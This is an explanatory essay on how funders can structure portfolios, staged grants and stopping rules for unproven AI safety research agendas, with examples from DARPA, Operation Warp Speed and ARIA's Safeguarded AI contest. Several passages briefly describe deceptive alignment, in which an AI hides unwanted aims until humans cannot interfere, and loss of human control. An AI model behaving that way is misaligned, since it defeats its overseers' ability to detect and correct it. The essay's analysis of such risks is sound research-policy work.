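# How funders should structure high-variance bets on unproven AI safety research agendas

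## The funder's problem and the choices open to it

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep AI systems, especially future systems more capable than people, from doing serious unintended harm. Researchers disagree about how to do this and work within different research agendas, each a set of connected questions and methods based on shared assumptions about what would make AI safe. Philanthropists and governments pay for much of the work outside the AI companies. Most agendas will probably achieve little, a few could matter a great deal, and nobody yet knows which, so a grant to any one of them is a high-variance bet.

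Funders have many agendas to choose from. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey from the consultancy Arb Research, sorts about 800 links into dozens of agendas. Three of them show how widely their starting points differ.

### Three agendas and their assumptions

Some researchers want proof that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a design with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks the system against the specification. The design yields a guarantee, which is at best a formal proof covering every input and otherwise a bound on the probability of a violation. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, which can leave out a great deal but must cover every future effect that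 bears on the specification. Such models remain hard to construct, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

Others think safety has to wait for a science of how neural networks learn. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) points out that most current techniques for alignment (getting an AI system's aims to match what people intend) work by changing the training data. The data shape the network's internal structures, which determine how it behaves on new inputs, but engineers choose the data without understanding those structures. Singular learning theory, the mathematics behind much of this agenda, predicts that learning will sometimes favour a simpler model over a more accurate one, so a network might settle on a rule that only roughly fits what its trainers wanted. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) places this work among several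 attempts at a "mechanics" of learning, and notes that it uses different tools from the others.

The debate agenda uses AI systems to check one another on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In the version that *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes, two systems argue over the best answer or action and narrow the dispute step by step to a single sub-problem, and human judges decide only that sub-problem. Proponents hope that a true claim is easier to argue for convincingly than a false one. Theorists are still looking for cases where this fails; *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute, is a recent example of this work.

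Several agendas may share a paradigm, a set of basic assumptions such as that safety should come from mathematical proof. *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) sorts the field by such assumptions. A researcher who expects future AI to resemble today's will run experiments on current systems, while one who doubts it will work from first principles. People also disagree about whether to define a concept such as harm explicitly or have the system learn it from human feedback, and about whether advanced AI will be a single agent or many separately trained parts.

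Alignment researchers do not share a single goal. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three things that researchers mean by alignment: that a system reliably does its task, that it does not worsen social ills, and that it does not pursue ends of its own and escape human control. Work that makes chatbots state fewer falsehoods is progress on reliability, and probably on social harm too. Someone worried about loss of control may object to the same work, because it makes systems more competent without making their aims any safer. So a funder that sets out to "fund alignment" has already favoured some of these goals over others, perhaps without noticing.

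### Why the agendas are unproven

The AI systems that most worry researchers do not exist yet, and nobody knows how they will be designed. Every experiment therefore uses a stand-in, and one of the disputed assumptions is that its results will carry over to those systems.

Success is also hard to observe. A capable system with unwanted long-term aims would have a reason to hide them until people could no longer interfere, a possibility Jha and colleagues discuss as deceptive alignment. A funder could therefore see good behaviour in a test whether the method had worked or had failed in the worst way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* uses Paul Christiano's distinction between low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions cannot do egregious harm, and high-stakes settings, where they can. In high-stakes settings, good average behaviour is weak evidence of safety, because even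 a million harmless answers may be followed by a disastrous one.

Funders of ambitious research in other fields have a milder form of this problem. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, observe that nobody can measure quickly enough for politicians how often a programme produces one-in-a-thousand ideas. But DARPA, the US defence research agency, could at least point to the internet afterwards, whereas if a safety method works, the visible result may be that nothing goes wrong.

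### Four choices

The funder has to decide how many agendas to back. It can hold a single-winner award, a competition that gives the whole main budget to one team, or build a portfolio, a set of grants chosen together so that they do not all fail for the same reason. A single award can support work that needs a large team, where a tenth of the money may produce none of the result. But it also carries concentration risk, the danger that one mistaken judgement or shared assumption ruins most of what the funder has paid for. Making more grants does not necessarily reduce this risk. Twenty grants for work based on the assumption that future AI will resemble today's language models are effectively one bet on that assumption. Krakovna concluded that a line of research is worth having if it helps cover reasonable assumptions that others neglect. Her example was the Machine Intelligence Research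 Institute, whose theoretical work was controversial but rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

The funder can also choose when to pay. Under staged funding, it pays a small sum first and decides on a larger one after seeing the results. The decision point is called a stage gate, where the funder continues, changes or ends support. Economists treat the small payment as an option because it buys the right, but not the obligation, to make the larger payment later. This limits the loss from a failure and keeps most of the gain from a success. But the option is worth little without an early signal, meaning evidence available by the gate about whether the agenda will eventually succeed. Safety agendas produce few good early signals, since a team can meet every milestone on present-day models and be no closer to a method for superhuman systems.

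The funder must also decide who picks the projects. Most public funders ask a panel of experts to score proposals, then work down the list of average scores. Averaging favours the proposals that the fewest reviewers object to, and Azoulay and colleagues cite research that found a bias against novelty in peer review. The alternative is discretion, which lets one person fund a proposal without a panel's ranking or against it. That person can back an idea that half the experts think is mistaken, but nobody is there to object if the choice is wrong. In AI safety, panel reviewers with one conception of alignment may also mark down work that serves another. Jha and colleagues recommend a separate pool of reviewers for each conception. Krakovna suggested a lottery among proposals that pass a quality filter.

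Finally, the funder decides how and when support ends. A grant can lapse on a fixed date, stop when the team misses a milestone, or run until someone with authority ends it. Ending a grant too early stops slow work that might have succeeded, while ending it too late ties up money and, often worse, people. The rule also affects behaviour from the first day, because a team that will lose its grant for missing a target has a strong incentive to propose an easy one.

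### The ARPA model, and two funders compared

One option is the ARPA model, which began at the Advanced Research Projects Agency, launched by the US Defense Department in 1958 after Sputnik and later renamed DARPA. The model relies on programme directors (DARPA calls them programme managers), technical experts who leave a university, a company or another government post to serve for three to five years. Each designs a programme around a gap in the technology, selects projects with wide discretion, revises budgets and milestones, and cancels projects that fall short. The agency has few layers, hires outside civil service rules and can sign contracts quickly. Azoulay and colleagues think the model suits a field with a clear mission, measurable sub-goals and an existing technology that few people have explored. They doubt that it suits the US government's BRAIN Initiative, because nobody can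 measure how well scientists understand the brain. A general theory of how networks learn looks like a poor candidate for the same reason, and a verifier for a defined class of systems looks like a better one.

ARPA-E, the US energy agency on this pattern, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American biomedical charity, answer the four questions very differently. An ARPA-E programme might divide $30 million among ten teams that all work on one technical challenge. A programme director chooses the teams, and about half the projects the agency picked between 2009 and 2015 would have missed the cut on reviewers' scores alone. The teams report every quarter, and the director can extend, shrink or cancel their work. Howard Hughes funds "people, not projects". It commits to individual scientists who share no common challenge, and lets them choose their own directions and change them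 without losing their funding when an idea fails.

A funder can mix features of these two packages. ARIA, a British agency modelled on ARPA, held a contest for a single £18 million award. It paid in stages but planned for one winner, whereas an ARPA-E programme would usually have several. DARPA has kept its programme managers but changed how it decides whether to end projects. In the 1960s and 1990s it largely relied on picking the right people, whereas the directors George Heilmeier (1975–77) and Tony Tether (2001–08) insisted on go/no-go reviews. The choices may still affect one another. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that discretion in picking projects works less well if nobody manages the projects afterwards, though researchers have yet to study such interactions.

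### What is different about safety

The problems described so far could also apply to research on batteries or biology, where a result that comes ten years late is still useful. But a safety method has to be ready before the systems that need it, and forecasters disagree by decades about when those systems will arrive.

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts for advanced AI sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given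 only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date. The institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050.

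That is a more demanding milestone than a superhuman AI researcher, and the panel answered in April and May, before METR's report. Similar forecasts have also underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) were the furthest behind, with AI experts closer but still too slow. None of this establishes 2027 as the date. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, and that surpassing humans in every field may require data that such research cannot supply. He also thinks that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI assistance does.

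The spread between forecasts matters more to a funder than any midpoint. An ARPA-E director can take 18 months to design a programme, and the projects then run for about three years. A director who started in December 2026 would therefore have final results in mid-2031, about four years too late on one forecast and nineteen years early on the other. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz rejects any plan that needs more time than that, and any plan with no fallback if events take longer. A grant portfolio in which every project depends on the same date being right carries concentration risk, however varied its science.

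The field also has few funders. In most sciences, a researcher turned down by one agency can try another, and the agencies' separate mistakes partly cancel out. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving says that it and its main partner, Good Ventures, account for a large share of safety philanthropy, and asks other funders to correct their blind spots. As an example, it says it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI had raised the returns to technical safety work, and was glad that a smaller independent fund was already paying for some. A funder can reasonably specialise when many others can cover the rest, but in AI safety one funder's refusal may end an agenda.

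When a battery project fails, the funder loses the grant, but a safety method can fail while people believe it works, and developers may then build or release a system they would otherwise have held back. Several AI companies have committed to producing safety cases or similar documents, which give the argument that a system is safe enough to use. Debate is one of the methods that argument could rely on.

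Suppose a grant costs *c* and has probability *p* of producing a result worth *V*. An ordinary high-variance bet has an expected value of *pV − c*, and one success can make up for many failures. A bet on a safety method must also account for *q*, the probability that the method fails but developers trust it, and *H*, the harm that follows. Its expected value is *pV − qH − c*. If *H* is as large as *V*, a grant with a 2% chance of success and a 3% chance of false confidence has negative expected value even if it costs nothing. *H* is smaller where developers would have gone ahead without any method, but a funder has little control over that. It has more control over *q*, which it can lower by paying people outside the team to try to break the method and by avoiding stage gates that release the next payment only after good results.

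## How many agendas to fund at once, and when to stop one

How many grants a funder should make depends on how the agendas' chances of success combine, so it can't be worked out from the expected value of a single grant. Economists have studied this question since the 1950s, mostly for weapons and industrial research.

### Parallel bets and shared assumptions

If a funder needs only one success and backs five agendas, each with a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). This assumes the agendas are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the others' chances.

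If all five agendas instead rest on the same assumption, for example that future AI will resemble today's language models, they all fail if it is false. If the assumption has a 50% chance of being true, each agenda needs a 20% chance of success when it is true to keep its overall 10% chance. The chance of at least one success is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or 34%. If the assumption has only a 20% chance of being true, each agenda needs a 50% chance of success when it is true, and the chance of at least one success falls to 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 19%.

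The expected number of successes is 0.5 in all three cases. When proposals share an assumption, they tend to succeed or fail together, so the funder more often gets nothing and sometimes gets several methods that do the same job. A panel that scores proposals one by one cannot detect this, because each proposal has a 10% chance of success in every case.

The same arithmetic gives the number of agendas to fund. Another agenda is worth adding if the amount it raises the chance of a success, multiplied by the value of that success, exceeds the agenda's cost. In the table, each agenda costs £18 million and a success is worth £1 billion.

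| Relation between the agendas | Chance that at least one of five succeeds | Number worth funding |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 17 |
| Same assumption, true half the time | 34% | 8 |
| Same assumption, true one time in five | 19% | 3 |

If the result were worth only £300 million, the funder should back five independent agendas, but only one from a group that shares the one-in-five assumption. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, uses more elaborate models and also concludes that the right number of parallel projects rises with the value of a success and with the uncertainty of each project. He also warns that an organisation running many projects may favour certain broad technical approaches, which lowers the return on any given number of projects.

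This arithmetic underlies Krakovna's case for choosing safety research by the assumptions it covers. If a funder already supports five agendas that share the one-in-five assumption, adding a sixth of the same kind, with the same 10% chance of success, raises the chance of at least one success by only 0.3 percentage points. An independent agenda with a 5% chance raises it by 4 points, and even one with a 1% chance raises it by 0.8. In 2017 Krakovna thought that too few people were working on AI systems built from many separate modules, or on less popular learning algorithms. She wanted grantmakers to keep bringing in researchers from different backgrounds. But her argument covers only reasonable assumptions, and someone has to judge which assumptions are reasonable, because an independent agenda with a one-in-a-thousand chance would add less than the sixth similar one.

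Vaccine funders have tried to make this kind of judgement formally. Gouglas and Marsh (2021), in *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections*, collected expert estimates for 16 projects on vaccine platforms, which are reusable methods of making vaccines. The estimated chances of success were low and overlapped heavily, so they gave little basis for ranking the projects. People surveyed about their preferences also saw falling returns to each extra investment in the same type of platform. A funder in that position may know more about the mix of projects it wants than about which projects are best.

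### When one large grant is better

Spending the whole budget on one agenda is worthwhile only if it gives at least as good a chance of success as splitting the money among several. If the alternative is five independent agendas with a 10% chance each, five times the money must raise the single agenda's chance from 10% to 41%. If all five depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being true, the single agenda only has to reach 19%. That is still close to the maximum, because an agenda that depends on this assumption can't have more than a 20% chance of success, however much money it gets.

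The comparison changes if research has a minimum viable scale, below which a team cannot do the work at all. Suppose the whole budget would give one agenda a 10% chance of success. Five independent grants of a fifth the size would give the same chance of at least one success if each team had about a 2.1% chance. If each smaller team has a 4% chance, the chance of at least one success rises to 18%. If the smaller teams cannot afford the necessary computing power or specialists and each has only a 0.5% chance, it falls to 2.5%. Roughly, the funder should concentrate its money when cutting a grant reduces the chance of success by a larger proportion than it reduces the cost. Applicants for large grants have a reason to claim that it does, and a funder can test the claim by asking what they would do with a fifth of the money.

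### Speed and cost

Parallel projects also save time. Scherer reworks an example from a 1961 paper by the economist Richard Nelson, in which an air force develops a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then reveal either a good design (40% of the time), which needs another $50 million and 20 months, or a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force develops a good design if it has one and a poor one otherwise.

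| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Building two prototypes at once is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second often saves the air force from finishing a poor design. Nelson left out the last strategy, building a second prototype only if the first is poor. Scherer added it and found it the cheapest and the slowest. On these figures, building two at once is better if a month's delay costs more than about $500,000. Nelson put the cost of delay at $1 million a month, which makes building three at once best.

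Early rankings of competing approaches can change, as they did during the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. US officials initially supported five ways of producing the bomb's material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. According to Scherer, the ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941, but less than a year later the government cancelled its production plant because the method had proved intractable. The Hiroshima bomb used material from two other processes.

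A funder can run projects in successive rounds, with several at once in each, and stop when one succeeds. Scherer modelled projects with a 1% chance of success each and found that planning for two rounds was substantially more profitable than planning for one. Adding a third or fourth round made little difference. At one level of benefits, the best single round had 108 projects and a 66% chance of success. The best two-round plan had an 83% chance and would use up to 174 projects, with the second round run only if the first failed. The expected wait rose from 1 year to 1.4 years.

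These calculations assume that a second success has no value. Scherer relaxes this assumption elsewhere, noting that the most profitable tenth of innovations bring in between 48% and 93% of the profits in the samples he cites. When successes differ this much in value, continuing after the first one can be worthwhile. Safety methods may also be worth more in combination if they fail in different circumstances.

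### Which agenda to try first

A funder with time to try agendas one after another must also choose the order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a simple version of this problem, now known as Pandora's box problem. A searcher pays to open boxes one at a time, each containing an unknown reward. She can stop whenever she likes, but keeps only the best reward she has found.

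Weitzman's rule uses an index, *z*, for each box. Imagine that a funder already holds a result worth *z*, and can pay *c* to try an agenda that has a chance *p* of producing a better result, worth *R*. If it stops, it has *z*. If it tries the agenda, it can expect *pR* + (1 − *p*)*z* − *c*, because it still has *z* after a failure. The index is the value of *z* at which the two choices are equally good:

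*z* = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*z* − *c*

*pz* = *pR* − *c*

*z* = *R* − *c*/*p*

The funder should try the agenda with the highest index first, and stop once it has a result worth more than the index of every untried agenda.

Taken alone, a long shot with *R* = 300, *p* = 0.1 and *c* = 10 has an expected value of 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20, while a safer agenda with *R* = 100, *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 10 has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. But the long shot's index is 300 − 10/0.1 = 200 and the safer agenda's is 100 − 10/0.5 = 80, so the funder should start with the long shot.

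The funder should start with the long shot because success with the safer agenda would not end the search. A funder holding a result worth 100 would still pay 10 for a one-in-ten chance of 300. If it starts with the safer agenda, it will always pay for both, but if it starts with the long shot, it has a 10% chance of not needing the safer one. The plan is worth 56 with the long shot first and 55 with the safer agenda first. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) gives the same explanation for a similar pair of options.

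A difference of 1 in 55 is small, as is the difference in Weitzman's own example (56.3 against 55.9). He also distinguishes the order in which to try projects from their value, so a funder that can afford only one of these two agendas should choose the safer one. His result therefore does not justify spending an entire budget on long shots. Nor does it favour a long shot whose prize is no larger than the others. If all the prizes are equal, the agenda with the best chance of success per pound has the highest index.

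Weitzman's model can also include a chance that trying an option causes an accident that destroys all the rewards and ends the search. In AI safety, this could happen if developers trusted a method that then failed. If the long shot carries a 5% risk of such an accident, its index falls from 200 to about 128. At a risk of about 12%, its index drops below the safer agenda's, assuming the safer agenda carries no such risk.

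Later work has tested how far the rule extends. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that a similar index remains optimal in many cases where the searcher learns about the remaining boxes while searching. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box*, let the searcher take a box without looking inside, and found that this option can change both the order in which to open boxes and when to stop. Developers can similarly deploy a safety method that nobody has properly tested.

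### What a deadline changes

Weitzman's model leaves out deadlines and parallel search. Suppose the funder in the example has time for only one round. It can try the safer agenda alone, which is worth 40, or pay 20 to try both at once. Trying both gives a 10% chance of 300 and a 45% chance of 100, so it is worth 55 after costs, only 1 less than the best plan without a deadline.

Funding two agendas at once adds little to the expected cost, because waiting to fund the second saves money only if the first succeeds. If most agendas are likely to fail, the funder will usually have to pay for the second anyway, and will have lost time by waiting. Very capable AI could plausibly arrive in 2030 or in 2050. A funder whose projects take three years can complete one round before 2030 and seven before 2050, so it should run more agendas at once than it would if it were sure of the later date.

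When agendas share an assumption, a funder has more reason to wait for the result of one before funding the next, because it can learn about the others from each failure. Suppose five agendas each have a 10% chance of success and all depend on an assumption that has a 20% chance of being true. If one fails, the chance of success for each of the others falls to 5.6%, and the funder can spend the money elsewhere. If the agendas are independent, the funder learns nothing about the others from one failure. A funder in a hurry should therefore fund agendas with different assumptions in parallel, and wait for the first results before funding near-duplicates.

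### What a first stage is worth

The funder can also fund many agendas while they are cheap and continue only a few when they become expensive. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended this to the US Air Force for cases where it wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small fraction of the total cost. RAND, the research institute that published the memorandum, adds in its description that the early work must be able to reduce the uncertainty substantially.

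An example shows the value of that condition. If an £18 million award has a 10% chance of success, the funder spends an average of £180 million per success. Suppose the funder first pays £1 million for a trial stage (these are roughly the sums in ARIA's contest), and the stage gate passes 80% of good agendas (those that would succeed with the full award) and 20% of bad ones. Of 100 agendas, 10 are good and 90 are bad, so 8 good ones and 18 bad ones pass. The funder spends £100 million on the tr 100 trial stages and £468 million on 26 full awards, or £71 million per success.

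If the gate is no better than a coin toss, it passes 5 good agendas and 45 bad ones. The funder then spends £1 billion on 5 successes, or £200 million each. This is worse than having no first stage, because the funder has paid for early results that don't help it tell good agendas from bad ones.

The signal need not be strong. With a first stage costing *s*, a full award costing *C* and a prior chance *p*, the gate reduces the cost per success if

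(*a* − *b*) × (1 − *p*) × *C* > *s*

where *a* is the share of good agendas that pass and *b* the share of bad ones. On the figures above, *a* has to exceed *b* by only about six percentage points. But *b* can also be larger than *a*, if teams that chose easy problems pass more often than the others. If half the good agendas pass and 60% of the bad ones do, the cost per success rises to £232 million. Nobody can yet calculate *a* and *b* for AI safety, because no agenda has reached a final verdict on superhuman systems.

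Cost per success is also the wrong measure if good agendas are scarce. If only five independent agendas are available, a funder that gives each one the full award spends £90 million for a 41% chance of at least one success. With the 80/20 gate, it spends about £28 million on average, but its chance falls to 34% because the gate rejects one good agenda in five. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the funder can do with the other £62 million. If fifteen agendas are available, it can put them all through the same gate for about £85 million and have a 71% chance of at least one success. Staging is therefore most useful to a funder with many agendas to choose from. A funder with few should set a lower bar or give rejected teams a second chance.

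### Why researchers converge too early

Researchers also choose what to work on, and their choices may not produce a good portfolio. Philosophers of science have studied this problem since Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Kitcher pointed out that if every scientist works on the most promising method, nobody works on the others, even when the community would do better to divide its effort among several.

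For example, suppose there are twelve researchers and two independent agendas. The more promising agenda has a 30% chance of success if all twelve work on it and a 25% chance if eight do. The other four would give the second agenda a 12% chance, so splitting up raises the chance of at least one success from 30% to 34%. But researchers who choose the agenda more likely to succeed will all join the first. Kitcher suggested that ambition can help. If the people on a successful agenda share the credit equally, each of the eight can expect about 3.1% of it and each of the four about 3%, so hardly anyone has a reason to switch.

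Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that the custom of giving the first discoverer nearly all the credit produces a division of labour close to the one society needs. This incentive may be weaker in AI safety, where it is hard to tell whether anyone has succeeded. Researchers there depend more on grants and peer approval, which both tend to go to work that already looks promising. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin note in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) that in pure science, both the problem and many of the possible ways to attack it are public knowledge. Everyone can therefore see which approach looks most promising.

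Early results can lead researchers to settle on the wrong approach. Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) gives the example of stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected bacteria, but a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found none, and most researchers turned to stomach acid as the explanation. The study's method could not reveal the bacteria that Barry Marshall and Robin Warren identified as a cause three decades later. Zollman then simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods, observe noisy results and share them with colleagues. When everyone sees everyone else's results, a run of unlucky results can lead the whole community to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were right more often. Making the scientists stubborn had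 a similar effect. But communities that were both stubborn and poorly connected could stay divided indefinitely, so Zollman concluded that diversity is useful only if it eventually ends.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied with *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They reran models of this kind with a wider range of settings and found that limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, little data in each round and a small difference between the methods. On easier problems, it mostly slowed people down. They advised against using the models to justify restricting communication.

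AI safety probably resembles the hard cases because its teams are small and its results ambiguous, although in the models every trial gives some real information about which method is better. In any case, a funder can get most of the benefit without restricting communication by paying a few researchers to continue with an unpopular agenda for a fixed period after a bad result. This matters most where one funder provides much of the money, as in AI safety.

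### Operation Warp Speed

The US government used a portfolio on a very large scale to get Covid-19 vaccines through Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments launched in May 2020. Officials narrowed about 100 candidate vaccines to 14 and then to eight, according to WGCU (2021), an American public broadcaster. General Gustave Perna, who ran operations, told the Senate that the plan called for two candidates on each of four platforms, so that a problem with the safety, effectiveness or manufacture of one would not make the whole programme fail (Perna, 2021, in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*). Each candidate also needed good early data and a realistic prospect of 100 million doses by mid-2021.

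The programme publicly backed six candidates on three platforms. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit office, notes that two of the platforms had never been used in a licensed vaccine: messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making a viral protein into the body's cells, and a harmless virus that delivers similar instructions. Only the third platform, which injects the protein itself, had a record of success. The table gives each company's share of the money, taken from GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), and its candidate's status on 27 March 2021. The efficacy figures, which measure the reduction in cases among vaccinated people, come from the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021).

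| Company | Platform | US obligations | Early efficacy | Status in March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $6.0bn | 95% | Authorised 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $5.3bn | 94.5% | Authorised 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Carrier virus | $2.1bn | 72% | Authorised 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Carrier virus | $1.6bn | 70% | No US application yet |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6bn | 95.6% | No US application yet |
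| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $2.2bn | None yet | In mid-stage trials |

A further $1.5 billion for supplies, extra factory capacity and distribution brought the total to at least $20 billion. Most of this was not research money. The Congressional Research Service lists about $1.4 billion in contracts specifically for development at Moderna, Janssen and Sanofi, and much larger sums for doses. According to WGCU, Pfizer wanted no money upfront, only an assured market if its vaccine worked.

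The results support spreading money across platforms. A cautious funder with one choice might well have picked the proven protein platform, but both of its candidates were months behind the two fastest, which came from a platform with no licensed product. The candidates' relative success also kept changing. US regulators ended the Janssen vaccine's authorisation in June 2023 at the company's request, when there was no demand for new lots, according to FDA's *Janssen COVID-19 Vaccine*. The Novavax vaccine, which arrived late in the emergency, received a full US licence in May 2025, with restrictions, according to CIDRAP's *FDA approves full license for Novavax's COVID vaccine*.

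The portfolio was less varied than its mix of platforms suggests, because all six vaccines train the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, the spike protein. If that had been the wrong target, all six would probably have failed. *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified* estimates that only about 7% of vaccine candidates in development between 1998 and 2009 would reach the market. Six independent candidates with that chance would have a 35% chance of at least one success, and several successes would be very unlikely. Five of Warp Speed's six candidates had reported efficacy of at least 70%. The candidates were better than average, since officials had picked them from about 100, but this result is also what one would expect if they shared an assumption that turned out to be true. Funders cannot judge from one good outcome how large the risk of a shared failure was.

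The programme gathered evidence in stages but committed much of the money without waiting for the results. Every company had to collect early data on safety and immune response from a small group before starting a large trial. Meanwhile the government paid for factories and began production, knowing that it might have to throw the doses away. This makes sense if a month's delay is far worse than a wasted factory, as in Nelson's example but with a much higher value placed on time. A separate candidate from Merck and the research organisation IAVI failed more cheaply. Another federal programme had committed $38 million to it when its developers dropped it in January 2021 because it was not effective enough.

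Clinical trials made it possible to choose among the candidates. The final trials began in July 2020 and were designed for 30,000 to 50,000 people each. The companies agreed on common measures of success so that officials could compare the vaccines. Covid-19 was spreading quickly, so the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people appeared within months, and regulators authorised two vaccines in December 2020.

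AI safety has no equivalent of the large clinical trials that tested Operation Warp Speed's vaccines. Experiments on today's models are closer to the early tests of immune response that came before those trials. A funder that copied Warp Speed's portfolio could reach its deadline with six surviving agendas and no good way to choose between them. It may therefore gain more from paying for better tests than from adding a seventh agenda.

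## ARIA's staged contest for a single £18 million award

In 2025 ARIA, the British agency modelled on ARPA, ran a staged contest for one AI safety agenda. It planned to pay up to five teams a small sum to write detailed plans, then give one winner £18 million. It called off the contest that autumn without choosing anyone, because the programme's director had come to expect much of what the winner was meant to build to exist soon anyway.

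### The gatekeeper

The contest was part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in December 2027. Its first director, David "davidad" Dalrymple, was the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and the programme set out to build the system that paper proposed, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. ARIA called this system a gatekeeper and explained how it would work in the call for proposals that opened the contest, *Safeguarded AI* (2025).

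For a power grid, engineers helped by AI assistants of roughly human ability would write a mathematical model of how the grid behaves and a specification of what must not happen, such as the probability of a blackout exceeding a set limit. A more capable AI, unsafe to release, would then work inside a sealed environment to produce a program that controls the grid and a proof certificate, which is a mathematical argument that the program meets the specification. A separate checker would test the certificate. The control program could then leave the sealed environment, and a simpler backup program would take over whenever a safety check failed.

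ARIA wanted to answer the objection that an AI system that provably meets a safety specification could never compete commercially. Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that ARIA also hoped a working demonstration would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

The programme had three technical areas: tooling, machine learning and applications. ARIA paid for them in very different ways.

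| Part of the programme | Task | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling: theory | Define mathematical languages for models, specifications and proofs | 22 projects |
| Tooling: platform and interfaces | Turn those languages into software for people and AI systems | £14.2m for an expected 3–6 teams |
| Machine learning | Adapt frontier AI to write the models, control programs and proofs | £18m for one non-profit |
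| Applications | Try the results in fields such as energy and medical supplies | Nine teams at first |

The number of theory projects comes from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on them. In August 2026, 15 of the projects were active and seven were closed. The £14.2 million figure is from Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of the 2025 platform call. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) gives the number of application teams.

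The 22 theory projects shared one task, a dissertation-length definition of the new languages, and most shared a style of mathematics. Ammann describes the programme's bet as category theory, which studies how structures combine, and its diagrams. If one team's language proved unworkable, another team's might replace it. But if nobody could model a real power grid well enough for a guarantee to mean anything, the theory, the platform and the machine-learning work would all lose most of their value for that purpose. Safeguarded AI was therefore a single bet on one paradigm, despite its many grants. That is normal for an ARPA-style programme, where whoever chooses the programmes is responsible for diversifying across paradigms.

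### Why ARIA wanted one winner

For its theory work, ARIA wanted many academic groups with overlapping strengths, publishing openly. It planned the opposite for machine learning, mostly for security reasons. An AI system that can model critical infrastructure and find reliable ways to control it could also help someone attack it. ARIA said in an earlier notice, *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, that it wanted the work done in a secure environment that would protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and even most concrete ideas for algorithms. Each additional organisation would have been another place where these could leak.

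ARIA also wanted control over who would own the results, so it required the winner to be a British non-profit with a board whose sole mission was to see that decisions about the technology served humanity. Companies and universities could not host the work directly, but either could set up an affiliated non-profit with its own board.

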